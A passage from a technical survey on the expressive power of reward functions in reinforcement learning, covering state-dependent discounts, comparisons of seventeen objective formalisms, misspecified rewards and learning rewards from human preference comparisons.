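With a constant discount, one step along the middle path must earn $70 - 80\gamma$, since that step followed by a future worth 80 is worth 70 in total. Similarly, one step along the high path must earn $60 - 70\gamma$. The middle step earns $10(1-\gamma)$ more, so staying in the middle forever is worth 10 more than staying high forever, whatever $\gamma$ is. In the table, it is worth 50 less. Every row can be fitted if the discount varies between steps. For example, a high step can earn 25 with a discount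 of 0.5, and a middle step 0 with a discount of 0.875.

This contradiction compares agents that start on different paths, but the watchman example gives a contradiction from a single start state. Suppose he earns 0 at the first lock whether he checks or skips it, 1 for checking the second lock and −1 for skipping it. The discount is 0.5 except after he skips the first lock, when it is 0.1, as if the owner usually sent him home at that point. The values of $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{21}$, $\pi_{22}$ and $\pi_{12}$ are then 0.67, 0.11, −0.11 and −0.67. No Markov reward with a constant discount gives this ranking, because placing $\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{21}$ requires checking the first lock to be better than skipping it, and placing $\pi_{22}$ above $\pi_{12}$ requires skipping it to be better.

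If the discount can also vary at the second door, the designer can produce 16 of the 24 strict rankings of the watchman's policies instead of 8. The other eight rank two diagonally opposite policies highest, as the exclusive-or task does. That task still cannot be expressed, because the argument against it relies on improving a policy one state at a time, which also works when the discount varies.

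Termination does make it possible to express the task "check at least one lock per round", which could not be expressed under the equal criterion. The designer sets the discount to 0 after the watchman checks the first lock, and gives a reward of −1 for skipping the second lock and 0 for everything else. The three acceptable policies then have value 0, and $\pi_{22}$ has a negative value. However, a learner that looks for the best action in every state will still always check the second lock, because the state does not show whether the watchman checked the first.

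A varying discount matters less if the designer cares only about the best policy. Pitis proves that for any constant discount below 1, there is a reward that keeps the optimal policy optimal and gives it the same value. This reward can still misrank other policies. On the cliff, with $\gamma = 0.9$, it makes staying high worth −30 and staying in the middle worth −20, so an agent that has to choose between these two wrongly stays in the middle.

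### Where the discount comes from

Three results derive the reward and the discount together. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, Pitis from preferences over pairs of a state and a policy, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh from preferences over finite trajectories. All three add to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms the condition that putting the same first step in front of two futures must not change which one the designer prefers. Pitis calls this condition dynamic consistency, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call it memorylessness.

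The discount follows in a few lines. Fix a first step $t$. The designer's ranking of futures is the same with $t$ in front as without it. Two expected utilities that give the same ranking can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, so

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\, u(\tau)$$

for every future $\tau$. The constant $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and the factor $m(t)$ is its discount. Nothing forces $m(t)$ to be the same for every step, so all three results deliver a Markov reward with a discount that may vary. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity, to fix every factor at 1.

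The results differ on which discount factors are possible. Bowling and colleagues keep them between 0 and 1. Pitis allows a factor above 1, which no probability of termination can reproduce, as long as rewards in the distant future are still discounted on average. In one of his examples, an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half of the time. Each attempt earns a reward of 25 and has a discount factor of 1.2, and a slip leads to a future worth 80. The value $U$ of trying to stay on the high path satisfies $U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80)$, which gives $U = 182.5$.

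A factor of 0 causes a different difficulty, because all futures tie after a step that ends the task. The step therefore changes the designer's ranking, which violates memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom with any non-negative factor, but their proof assumes a positive one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) repairs this by requiring that a step either preserve the ranking or make all futures tie. The paper also drops continuity, the axiom that rules out absolute priorities. The reward then becomes a list of numbers, compared in order of priority, and the discount becomes a matrix.

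In principle, a designer can find the discount by comparing a step taken once with the same step taken twice in a row. The single step has utility $r(t)$ and the double step has utility $r(t) + m(t)\,r(t)$, so the two utilities determine $m(t)$ unless the reward is 0. Bowling and colleagues build an algorithm on such comparisons. The designer may have to judge impossible histories, since the watchman can't check the first lock twice in a row. Pitis objects to such comparisons, giving the example of a chess player asked to evaluate the same pawn move played three times in a row.

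The agent also has to learn the discount. Bowling and colleagues suggest either sending it as a second signal or giving the agent rewards that the designer has already discounted. In the second case, each reward depends on the product of all past discounts, so from the agent's point of view the reward is no longer Markov.

### Two objectives with different discounts

If several objectives share a discount, a weighted sum of their rewards is a single Markov reward. This fails when the discounts differ. Suppose a designer adds the values of two objectives, one with a discount of 0.5 and the other with a discount of 0.9. A reward of 1 to both after $t$ steps is worth $0.5^t + 0.9^t$, which is 2 with no delay, 1.4 after one step and 1.06 after two. The first step of delay multiplies the value by 0.70 and the second by 0.76, and later ratios approach 0.9. With a constant discount, all these ratios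 would be equal.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that even a discount that varies with the state and action does not let a Markov reward combine objectives with different discounts. Take two plans that tie under the first objective but not under the second. Adding the same step before both plans multiplies the difference in their combined value by the second objective's discount. If the plans instead tie under the second objective but not under the first, the same step multiplies the difference by the first objective's discount. A single discount for that step would have to equal both. The proof assumes that the combined preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that two plans tie under it whenever they tie under every objective.

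His example is an agent that chooses at each step between play, which earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and work, which earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1, working forever is worth 3, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, and playing twice before working forever is worth 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play now and work from the next step on.

Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27. When tomorrow comes, it values play at 0.5 again and work at 0.3. If it recalculates at each step, it puts off work every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

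Pitis fixes this by adding one number per objective to the state, to track how much weight that objective has left. At each step, he multiplies this weight by the objective's discount and divides it by a common discount. With a common discount of 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play is multiplied by 5/9 at each step.

| Step | Weight on play | Reward for play | Reward for work | Better action |
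|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Play |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.3 | Work |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.154 | 0.3 | Work |

The reward is now Markov on the larger state, and the agent plays once and then works. The common discount does not affect the ranking of plans from the start, because it cancels out of the total. It does affect how the designer compares situations reached through different histories, and Pitis leaves open how to choose the discount.

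The drawback of this repair is that the preferences at the first step bind the agent forever. That suits a person who wants to stop procrastinating, but it is harder to defend for a system that serves several generations of people. Pitis proposes a compromise in which the remembered weights drift back toward their current values at a rate the designer sets. He tests it on a version of the example in which the agent comes to value occasional play. With no memory, the agent plays for five steps and then every ten steps, which scores 2.635 under the first step's preferences. With slow drift, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every ten steps, which scores 3.198 out of a possible 3.200 under the same preferences.

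### Changing one's mind about the future

People show similar reversals. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but takes the \$100 when day 100 arrives. With a constant daily discount $\gamma$, the person would compare $110\gamma$ with 100 on every day, so the preference couldn't change.

Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward after $t$ days by $1/(1+t)$, does produce the change in preference. Today, the two sums are worth about 1.08 and 0.99. On day 100, they are worth 55 and 100. The hyperbolic weight equals the average of $\gamma^t$ over all discounts between 0 and 1, so a hyperbolic discounter is like the agent that works and plays, but with infinitely many objectives instead of two.

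For a task of fixed length, a designer can express the plan that looks best on day 0 by adding a clock to the state and multiplying the reward on day $t$ by $1/(1+t)$, with no further discount. An agent that maximizes this reward waits for the \$110. No reward reproduces both of the person's rankings, even with memory, because the rankings put the same two outcomes in opposite orders.

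## Comparing the expressive power of seventeen formalisms

Reward machines, temporal logic, average rewards and nonlinear objectives can each express some tasks that a Markov reward can't. Subramani and colleagues ask whether any of them can express everything the others can. They compare 17 formalisms (ways of specifying an objective) in pairs.

### What counts as more expressive

In their definition, one formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. One ranking in one environment is therefore enough to show that a formalism is not at least as expressive as another. The rankings are complete, may contain ties and include randomized policies. The designer can write a new objective for each environment and choose its discount factor, which Abel and colleagues treat as part of the environment.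 The paper settles the comparison for all $17^2 = 289$ ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies instead of optimal policies, partly because training often stops short of an optimal policy. Under this strict test, a discounted reward that makes "never leave the safe region" the only optimal policy still fails to express "always safe" because it ranks the other policies differently than that objective does. If two of the 17 formalisms can express the same rankings, they can also express the same optimal policies, but some that differ on rankings might still match on optimal policies.

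### The order

In the table, $G$ is the return of a trajectory $\xi$, $f$ is any function the designer chooses, and a trajectory lottery is the probability distribution over trajectories that a policy produces.

| Formalisms | What ranks a policy | Which others they include |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Expected return, $\mathbb{E}[G]$ | None |
| Limit-average rewards | Long-run average reward per step | None |
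| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the run satisfies a formula | None |
| Reward machines | Expected return, with a finite memory | Markov rewards |
| Regularized rewards | Expected return minus a penalty on the action probabilities in each state | Markov rewards |
| Wrapped expected return | $f(\mathbb{E}[G])$ | Markov rewards |
| Functions of trajectories; wrapped returns, with one reward or several | $\mathbb{E}[f(\xi)]$; $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$; $\mathbb{E}[f(G_1,\dots,G_k)]$ | Markov rewards, limit averages, temporal logic, reward machines |
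| Functions of occupancy measures, of several expected returns, or of trajectory lotteries | One number for each such object | Everything above |
| Functions of policies | Any number for each policy | Everything above |
| Rankings of occupancy measures, of vectors of expected returns, or of trajectory lotteries | Any ranking of such objects | Everything above except functions of policies |
| Policy orderings | Any ranking of policies | Everything |

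Formalisms that share a row are equally expressive. Among limit averages, temporal logic, reward machines, regularized rewards and wrapped expected returns, none can express everything that another can.

Reward machines and temporal logic can each express things the other can't, which conflicts with a common ranking of the two. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than temporal logic because they can't express conditions on an infinite run. But no temporal logic formula can strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, and none can express "check the lock at every even step", which a reward machine with two states can track.

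### Why some formalisms are equal

A function of a trajectory's return can express as much as an arbitrary function of the trajectory, even though the return is a single number. This is because a designer can choose the rewards so that the return encodes the whole trajectory.

Suppose the watchman gets 0 for checking the first lock, 1 for skipping it, 2 for checking the second and 3 for skipping it, with a discount factor of 0.1. His return is a decimal number whose digits list what he did. The policy $\pi_{12}$ gives 0.3030…, and $\pi_{21}$ gives 1.2121…. Different runs have different returns, so any function of the run can be written as a function of the return. If $f$ is 1 at these two numbers and 0 elsewhere, $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ expresses the exclusive-or task and is 0 for the coin-tossing watchman. The same construction works for $n$ possible transitions, with rewards of $0, 1, \dots,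 n-1$ and any positive discount factor below $1/n$.

The published proof that functions of trajectories include limit averages has a small gap. It assumes that the average of bounded rewards always converges, but the average never settles if the reward switches between 0 and 1 at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The result still holds because a stationary policy in a finite environment produces such runs with probability 0.

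A function of several expected returns can express any objective that a function of the occupancy measure can. The construction uses a separate reward function for each transition, which equals 1 on that transition and 0 on all others. The expected return under each reward function is the expected discounted number of times its transition occurs, so these returns together make up the occupancy measure.

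Trajectory lotteries belong in the same group because an occupancy measure determines the lottery. The measure determines the policy in every state the agent visits, and the policy determines the probability of every trajectory. (The published proof instead compares how often two actions lead to the same next state, a comparison that fails if they lead to different ones.) The same argument applies to the three kinds of rankings, with a ranking in place of the function.

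### Tasks that separate them

**A threshold on a probability.** Suppose a courier can take a safe road or a fast one, and the designer's only requirement is that the courier take the safe road at least half of the time. A wrapped expected return can express this if the reward is 1 for the safe road and 0 for the fast one, and $f$ is 1 when the expected reward is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a designer prefers a courier who is always safe to one who is always fast, and wants a courier who tosses a coin between the two to tie with the safe one. No function averaged over trajectories can express these preferences. The safe trajectory must score higher than the fast one, so the coin-tosser's average falls strictly between them. For the same reason, functions of trajectories can't express every regularized reward, since a penalty on randomizing can put the coin-tosser below both of the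 others.

**Mixtures with the same average.** A wrapped expected return depends on the agent's behavior only through one number. Suppose an agent chooses among three rooms at each step and should eventually visit all of them. If the rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 2, always choosing the middle one has the same expected return as choosing all three equally often, so $f$ assigns both the same value even though only the second completes the task. Other rewards have the same problem, because some mixture of rooms always matches the middle reward. Temporal logic can express the task in one line.

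The exclusive-or task, on the other hand, needs only one wrapped return. Suppose the watchman earns −1 for checking the first lock and 1 for skipping it, and the rewards are swapped for the second lock. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the expected returns of $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are −2 and 2, while those of $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are −2/3 and 2/3. Applying $f(x) = |x|$ gives both acceptable policies, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, a value of 2 and the other two a value of 2/3. Regularized rewards can't rank both acceptable policies above the others. The penalty at each door depends only on what the watchman does there, so the values of the acceptable policies still have the same sum as those of the unacceptable ones.

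**Steps that count only if they recur.** The best-known gap between Markov rewards and limit averages comes from the jump in the value of "always safe" when the chance of leaving reaches zero, but Subramani and colleagues also give an example without a jump. Their example can be told with a worker who starts at home, takes road A or road B to a site, and then either stays there forever or goes home after each visit. The designer ranks staying first, whichever road he took, then commuting by A, then commuting by B. A limit average can express this ranking because a road affects the average only if he keeps using it. A discounted Markov reward cannot, because it must give both roads the same reward to make the two staying policies tie, and then the two commuting policies tie as well.

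A ranking of policies can distinguish two policies that differ only in states neither one reaches, but a formalism that depends only on occupancies or trajectories cannot, because these are the same for both policies.

**Absolute priority.** Lexicographic priority ranks the watchman's policies by his probability $p$ of checking the first lock and uses his probability $q$ of checking the second only to break ties. No assignment of real numbers to all his policies gives this ranking, so no Markov reward does. For each $p$, the score would have to rise as $q$ goes from 0 to 1, so the scores at $q=0$ and $q=1$ would bound an interval of positive length. Intervals for different $p$ can't overlap, because a policy with a higher $p$ always ranks higher. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as values of $p$, but the rational numbers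 are countable and the values of $p$ are not. This proof needs infinitely many policies. A computer that stores probabilities to finite precision can represent only finitely many, and real numbers can always rank those.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results rest on technicalities. The equality between wrapped returns and functions of trajectories is the clearest case. A standard floating-point number holds about 16 decimal digits, so the watchman's return can record only about 16 steps. A grid with 50 cells and four actions has $50 \times 4 \times 50 = 10{,}000$ conceivable transitions, which requires a discount below 0.0001. Each step then takes up four digits, so the return records only four steps.

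They suggest repeating the comparison with restrictions on $f$, such as continuity or monotonicity. If $f$ is continuous, $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ changes continuously with the policy, so it can't express "always safe" and no longer matches the expressive power of functions of trajectories. If $f$ is strictly increasing, $f(\mathbb{E}[G])$ ranks policies exactly as the Markov reward does. This form is more expressive than a Markov reward only when $f$ is flat somewhere or switches between increasing and decreasing.

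The number of rewards is unlimited, but $|S|(|A|-1)$ well-chosen ones are enough to identify an occupancy measure, because occupancy measures satisfy one balance equation per state. That is two rewards for the watchman and 150 on the grid, where one reward per transition would require 10,000. Writing a sensible function of 150 expected returns is still hard.

The requirement of a constant discount below 1 matters more. With the transition-dependent discount, a designer can give a reward of −1 for leaving the safe region and set the discount to 1 while the robot is inside and 0 once it leaves. Each policy's value is then minus the probability that the robot ever leaves, so these values rank policies exactly as the formula "always safe" does. Subramani and colleagues leave varying discounts to future work, so their table doesn't show how much of the gap between rewards and temporal logic would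 remain if the discount could vary.

Restricting the comparison to stationary policies changes which formalisms are more expressive than others. Suppose one policy tosses a coin once and then follows $\pi_{12}$ or $\pi_{21}$ forever, while another tosses a coin at every step to choose its action. The two have the same occupancy measure under every discount, but a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the last one assigns them values of 1 and 1/2 at $\gamma = 0.5$. Rankings of occupancy measures therefore cannot express everything that reward machines can when policies may depend on history, although they can when all policies are stationary. Subramani and colleagues note this failure for occupancy measures but leave the same question open for functions and rankings of several expected returns. The same example shows that these fail too, because both policies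 have the same expected return under every Markov reward function.

All the negative results also hold for history-dependent policies, because a formalism that can't rank the stationary policies in a given order can't produce that order within a ranking of a larger set of policies.

Finally, a designer may not need the most expressive formalisms. In an environment with finitely many trajectories, if her preferences between lotteries over them satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some function of trajectories expresses those preferences. The courier's threshold violates independence, and absolute priority violates continuity. Subramani and colleagues concede that one might wonder whether there is much to gain from going beyond functions of trajectories. That depends on whether she wants to value a coin toss as highly as the better of its two outcomes, as the threshold requires.

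### Expressive power and ease of optimization

The comparison doesn't measure how hard each formalism is to optimize. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general, and conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize. Their suspicion is well founded for functions of trajectories, since an arbitrary function can depend on steps so late that no learner will reach them, and even a smooth function of the visits in a single run can be NP-hard to optimize.

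More expressive formalisms aren't always harder to optimize, though. A wrapped expected return can express the exclusive-or task, but it is nearly as easy to optimize as a Markov reward. The designer finds one policy with the highest expected return and one with the lowest. Mixtures of the two reach every value in between, so she only has to find where $f$ is largest on that interval. Regularized rewards also fit the usual step-by-step methods, since the penalty depends on one state at a time. Temporal logic can't express everything that either formalism can, yet no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for "always safe" from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

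Many newer formalisms fall outside the 17. Donnelly and colleagues list extensions that add stacks and numbers to reward machines. With bounded, discounted rewards, these extensions can express everything ordinary reward machines can, but they are strictly less expressive than functions of trajectories because their values are still continuous in the policy. Kazemi and colleagues combine the memory of a reward machine with an average reward. Their learning guarantee covers only some goals and environments, but their work shows that a designer can combine features of different formalisms.

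Methods that learn an objective from people usually train a model to output a number for each transition, which assumes that a Markov reward can express the task. Subramani and colleagues cite early work on learning reward machines, temporal-logic formulas and average rewards instead, and call for more research on this.

### Goals as a language

Abel and Ho argue that expressive power is only one property of a goal representation. If we treat the reward as syntax and the preference over policies as its meaning, two representations with the same meaning can still differ in how easily an agent computes, learns or combines goals with them.

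One of their examples is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward himself for each improvement on the previous day's time. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, he earns the most reward by alternately slowing down and improving. Andrew Ng and others introduced the safe form in 1999, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each step for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Over an infinite run, the discounted added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, although the agent may learn much faster.

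Formalisms can also differ in whether they can combine goals. Markov rewards can express "check at least one lock" and "skip at least one lock" separately, as sets of acceptable policies under the range criterion. Requiring both gives the exclusive-or task, which no Markov reward can express. In temporal logic, joining two formulas with "and" always gives another formula.

Abel and Ho also tabulate goal languages by what they can express and whether they support dynamic programming, which computes values backward one step at a time. Their table lists average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. If we compare the policy rankings each formalism can express, this is true only in the sense that both can express some rankings that Markov reward cannot, since each also cannot express some that Markov reward can.

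Comparisons of expressive power don't measure whether a person can write the objective correctly. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) studies how well people without AI expertise can direct an AI system with goals and rewards, and how well they can predict the behavior a given objective will produce.

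## When the intended task cannot be expressed: misspecified rewards

A reward is misspecified if an agent that maximizes it does something other than what the designer wanted. The usual explanation is that the designer made a mistake, such as forgetting a side effect or setting a penalty too small. But if no Markov reward expresses the task, every Markov reward is misspecified, however careful the designer is.

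The watchman's exclusive-or task is the smallest case. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal, because the values of the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same sum. Half the time, an agent that picks one of the four at random will check both locks or neither. Better data and longer training can't help, because the designer already knows the environment exactly and the agent already optimizes perfectly.

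She can give up one of the acceptable policies instead. With a reward of 1 for checking the first lock, 1 for skipping the second and 0 otherwise, $\pi_{12}$ has value 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$, $\pi_{11}$ has 4/3, $\pi_{22}$ has 2/3 and $\pi_{21}$ has 0. A fully trained agent now does what she wants, but $\pi_{21}$, her other acceptable policy, ranks last. If the first lock jams and the watchman has to walk past it, he still skips the second under this reward, so he checks neither.

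### Wrong numbers, a poor state or the wrong kind of objective

A reward can fail for several reasons, and each has its own remedy.

| What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | Each step costs 1 and the fire costs 10, so an agent far from the goal walks into the fire | Raise the penalty for the fire |
| The state omits something the agent saw earlier | The watchman's state doesn't show whether he checked the first lock | Add memory |
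| The state omits something the agent never sees | The coffee robot can't hear requests | Add a sensor |
| The objective is not an expected total of rewards | Do as well as possible on the worse of two expected totals | Change the objective |

A suitable Markov reward exists on the designer's current states only in the first row. In the middle two rows she needs a better state representation, and in the last row no amount of memory helps.

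A badly tuned reward and a task that no reward can express can look the same to someone watching the agent. Suppose a designer wants a watchman to check exactly one of two locks, and she pays him the same amount for each lock he checks. He checks neither, so she raises the amount until it is positive, and he starts checking both. She lowers it, and he goes back to checking neither. Each adjustment looks like ordinary tuning, but no amount makes him check exactly one.

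### Learning the reward from comparisons

Designers often avoid choosing numbers by asking people to compare short clips of behavior. A model then learns a reward for each step that accounts for the answers. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^0$ to

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{G(\sigma^0)} + e^{G(\sigma^1)}}$$

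where $G$ is the undiscounted sum of the learned rewards in a clip. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most work assumes that a Markov reward underlies people's answers.

The exclusive-or task shows what happens when no Markov reward can express the intended task. Each clip shows one round, and people always prefer a round with exactly one check to a round with two or none. Let $x$ be the learned reward for checking the first lock minus the reward for skipping it, and let $y$ be the same difference at the second lock. The best-fitting values of $x$ and $y$ depend on which clips people compared.

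| Comparisons in the data | Learned $x$ and $y$ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| All four pairs equally often | 0 and 0 | Anything, since all policies tie |
| Pairs that include "only the first lock" three times as often as pairs that include "only the second" | 1.10 and −1.10 | Checks only the first lock |
| Pairs that include "neither lock" three times as often as pairs that include "both locks" | 1.10 and 1.10 | Checks both locks |

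Every label in all three datasets is correct. In the first, the model predicts each answer with probability 1/2, however many labels it receives. In the other two, its reward agrees with 75% of the labels, but only one of the resulting agents is acceptable. A designer can't tell these two cases apart from the model's accuracy alone.

### Do people judge behavior step by step?

Some evidence comes from people who train an agent by reacting to each of its actions. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behavior was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the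 worker's group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route.

Workers judged the first step of that third episode very differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. The average was 9.8 if it had behaved badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well. Only the group with the badly behaved dog differed significantly from the others.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which measures how much better the action is than what the learner currently does. This explains why workers praised a mediocre step after bad behavior. The fit is imperfect, because the dog's actions have an advantage of zero when it repeats its acceptable route, so it should not get −18.3. A Markov reward with a small penalty per step and a large one for green cells can still express the task, and the mistake is to treat the workers' feedback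 as that reward.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and others, 2022) studies how to learn rewards from judgments of whole trajectories. It uses five tasks whose rewards depend on history. In one, the agent must collect a key before reaching a treasure, but the state shows only the agent's position. When predicting the total reward of a trajectory on this task, a model that scored each step separately had a mean squared error of 7.76, while three models with a learned memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The best type of memory model usually predicted better than the step-by-step model even with almost 30% of its training labels swapped.

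These labels came from a program, and the experimenters designed the tasks to require memory. The results show how much harm the Markov assumption does when it is false, but not how often it is false for people.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, supplied the human labels themselves. Their model is a transformer, a neural network that reads a whole sequence. It gives each step a reward that depends on the steps before it, and a weight that depends on the whole clip. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, ran a similar comparison with labels from about 100 paid workers who had no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. Both teams then trained an agent on the learned reward with an offline algorithm, which learns from recorded behavior without acting. The table shows the results for implicit Q-learning, the one algorithm both teams used. A score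 of 100 means expert performance, except for the robot arm, where the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Labels | Tasks | Reward per step | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Mazes | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Researchers | Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Researchers | Robot arm | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Paid workers | Walking, hopping and running | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Paid workers | Mazes | 55.9 | 56.1 |
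| Paid workers | Robot hand | 49.3 | 54.1 |

Not all of the large gains in the first study come from history. Kim and colleagues also tested labels from a script that added up the benchmark's own step rewards. History can't matter for those labels, but the transformer did well anyway, which they attribute to its reward being easier to learn from. A simpler model with memory but without the weights scored only 24.3 in the mazes and did worse than the step-by-step model on the robot arm.

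The scripted labels in the second study allow a better test. Yuan and colleagues report averages for three groups of tasks and three algorithms. The transformer's average was higher than the step-by-step model's in four of these nine cases with scripted labels and in eight with human labels. With the TD3BC algorithm, replacing scripted labels with human ones lowered the step-by-step model's average on the locomotion tasks from 74.8 to 51.9 and raised the transformer's from 63.3 to 71.8. This suggests that people's answers reflect something that a separate score for each step misses, although the transformer may simply be less affected by noisy labels. Each result comes from only three training runs, and scores on single tasks varied widely. On one hopping task, the step-by-step model scored 87 and the transformer 23.

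Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the same workers' labels in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and chose the step-by-step model for their own method because they found it more stable. The evidence that human preferences in these tasks depend on history is therefore suggestive at best.

All three studies with human labels provide even less evidence about inexpressible tasks, because they mostly score agents by the benchmark's own reward, which is Markov. One exception is a double backflip task, in which Kim and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to rotate twice per jump, which requires counting rotations. The agent with the transformer's reward learned the task, but the agent with a Markov reward did not.

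### One score for a whole episode

A designer can also ask people to rate whole episodes instead of individual steps. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), a person puts each episode into one of $K$ categories, and the agent maximizes the expected category. In *VLP* (2025), a model gives each trajectory a single score based on a video of the behavior and a written instruction.

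Like other history-dependent rewards, a score for a whole episode can express the exclusive-or task, and the agent may need memory to act on it. The learner also has to work out which steps contributed to the score. If it credits each action with the average score of the episodes that contain it, it is assuming a Markov reward again. Scoring whole episodes doesn't help with maximin over expected totals or with modal tasks, because the agent still maximizes the expected score of what happened.

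For a language model, the state can be the text written so far. This state contains the history, so a reward that depends only on it can score complete texts in any way the designer likes.

### What a designer can do

A designer who suspects that her task is inexpressible can work through four options, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Test the task.** In a small model of the environment, she can run the linear program of Abel and colleagues, which finds a reward or reports that none exists. If she only has comparisons between clips, she doesn't need to know the transitions. She takes two clips that pass through the same state at the same step and exchanges everything from that step on. Under a Markov reward, the two new clips have the same total return as the two originals. If people prefer both originals to both new clips, no Markov reward agrees with them. Exchanging the second halves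 of "check, skip" and "skip, check" gives "check, check" and "skip, skip".
2. **Add memory.** She can write a reward machine or let a model learn what to remember, and then repeat the test on the larger state. Alinejad (2025), in *RLAF*, uses a finite automaton in place of human judges to compare trajectories, and learns a reward from these comparisons. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) asks for the smallest addition to the state that allows step-by-step evaluation of a given set of preferences.
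3. **Change the objective.** If memory doesn't help, she can use constraints, a nonlinear function of visits or a limit average, and accept the special algorithms and weaker guarantees that come with them.
4. **Accept an approximation.** She chooses a Markov reward whose optimal policy she can live with, and checks what the agent does when training stops early or the environment changes.

When rewards depend on history, the agent needs memory too. Early and colleagues trained agents with the correct history-dependent rewards but without the hidden information that determined them, and these agents did poorly. In two of the five tasks, the best agents with a learned memory outperformed agents that saw the true hidden information. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a harder case, in which the next observation also depends on the whole history, and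 compares agents with the best policy that can use that whole history.

### What an approximation costs

The regret of an approximation is how far the learned policy falls short of the best one by the designer's own standard. Skalse and Abate list the worst-case regret as an open question. If the agent optimizes perfectly, results about optimal policies answer part of that question.

Every Markov reward has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. If the designer can't control how the agent breaks ties, the agent may follow that policy, so no Markov reward can guarantee a better result than the best stationary deterministic policy. A reward of 0 for the best one's actions and −1 for all others guarantees that result. The smallest regret the designer can guarantee is therefore the gap between the best policy of any kind and the best stationary deterministic policy.

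| Task | Best policy of any kind | Best stationary deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or: 1 if acceptable, 0 if not | 1 | 1 |
| Vamplew and Foale's two rewards: average of each episode's smaller total | 4 | 2 |
| Two rooms: the smaller share of time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two rooms, at least half the time in the costly one: average cost (lower is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

The gap is zero in the first row and as large as it can be in the third, so no useful bound covers all tasks.

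Choosing the reward whose values come closest to the designer's scores can be a bad strategy. In the exclusive-or task, the two acceptable policies score 1 and the other two score 0. Under any Markov reward, the values of the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair must have equal sums, so at least one value differs from its score by 1/2 or more. Only a reward that gives all four policies the value 1/2 keeps every error to 1/2, and it leaves the agent to choose at random. A reward that makes $\pi_{12}$ the only optimal policy fits the scores worse but leads to acceptable behavior.

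If a reward's values are within $\epsilon$ of the designer's scores for every policy, its optimal policy has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$. A close fit is therefore safe when one exists. For the exclusive-or task, this bound is 1, the largest possible regret, so it provides no guarantee.

### Are bad numbers the bigger problem?

One could object that rewards mostly fail in practice because someone chose the wrong numbers for a task that a Markov reward can express. Work that Abel and colleagues cite in their review of misspecification supports this view. Littman and others discuss how hard it is to choose a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and Hadfield-Menell and others discuss well-meant rewards that led to unintended behavior. A robot's designer may not know the right trade-off between speed and scuffed walls, even if a Markov reward can express it.

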